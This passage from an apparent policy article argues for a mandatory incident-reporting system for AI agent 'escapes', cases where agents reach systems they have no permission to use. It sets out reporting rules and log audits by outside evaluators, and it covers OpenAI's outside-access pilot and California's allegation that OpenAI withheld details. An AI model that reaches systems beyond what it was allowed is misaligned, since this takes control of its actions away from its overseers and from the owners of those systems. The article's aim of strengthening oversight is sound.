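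### A reporting system that could settle the dispute

SB 53 won't provide the missing data, because it doesn't require developers to report most escapes that hurt nobody. Ziosi and co-authors say California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The federal FRONTIER bill would go further. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post from July 2026, the bill sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident don't require harm. Coglianese and Crum suggest a compulsory central system for reporting AI incidents, and point to the anonymous channel for reporting dangerous behaviour by airline pilots.

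To satisfy the critics, a system would also have to reveal what developers had missed or left out. It would need at least these rules:

- **One definition.** Every developer reports any case in which an agent reaches a system that it had no permission to use, whether or not anyone is hurt.
- **A clock that starts at detection.** The developer reports within a few days of first noticing the event, even if it doesn't yet understand it.
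- **Context for the totals.** The developer says how many runs it carried out, how many it searched, and how long it took to detect and stop each escape.
- **An independent search.** Outside evaluators examine a random sample of the developer's logs and compare what they find with its reports.
- **Results for each developer.** The regulator publishes the figures by company, without details that would help an attacker, so that a bad record can't disappear into an industry total.

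The independent search would give a rough estimate of how many escapes nobody reported. Suppose a developer reports 80 escapes, and evaluators searching separately find 20, 10 of which the developer also reported. The developer caught half of the evaluators' cases, so it probably caught about half of all cases, which would put the total at around 160. If some escapes are so well hidden that both searches tend to miss them, the total is higher.

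OpenAI has begun to give outsiders some of the access they would need. In November, Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that a pilot programme would admit four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to OpenAI's internal systems. But Apollo can study only models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance, so OpenAI can keep it away from the worst periods. OpenAI can also withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

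The law would also have to avoid punishing honesty. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 cases, and California is using that admission against it in court. Other developers may conclude that they should search for such cases less thoroughly. If OpenAI ignored signs of earlier escapes and withheld details, as the state alleges, California had good reason to act. But a reporting law should punish concealment much more heavily than a promptly reported escape that did little damage.

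With several years of such data, supporters and critics of self-regulation could test their claims. If supporters are right, developers with stronger safety programmes should have fewer serious escapes and stop them sooner, and their figures should improve after they fix a weakness. Critics will have the better case if evaluators keep finding large numbers of unreported cases, or if a developer's written programme has no relation to its results.

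This would settle the question only for dangers that leave traces in a developer's logs. Someone who uses a model's advice to work on a biological weapon may do so in a private laboratory, where a failed attempt leaves no trace the developer can see. For such dangers, a regulator who relied on a good record on escapes could be as badly mistaken as BP was when it relied on the injury rates.
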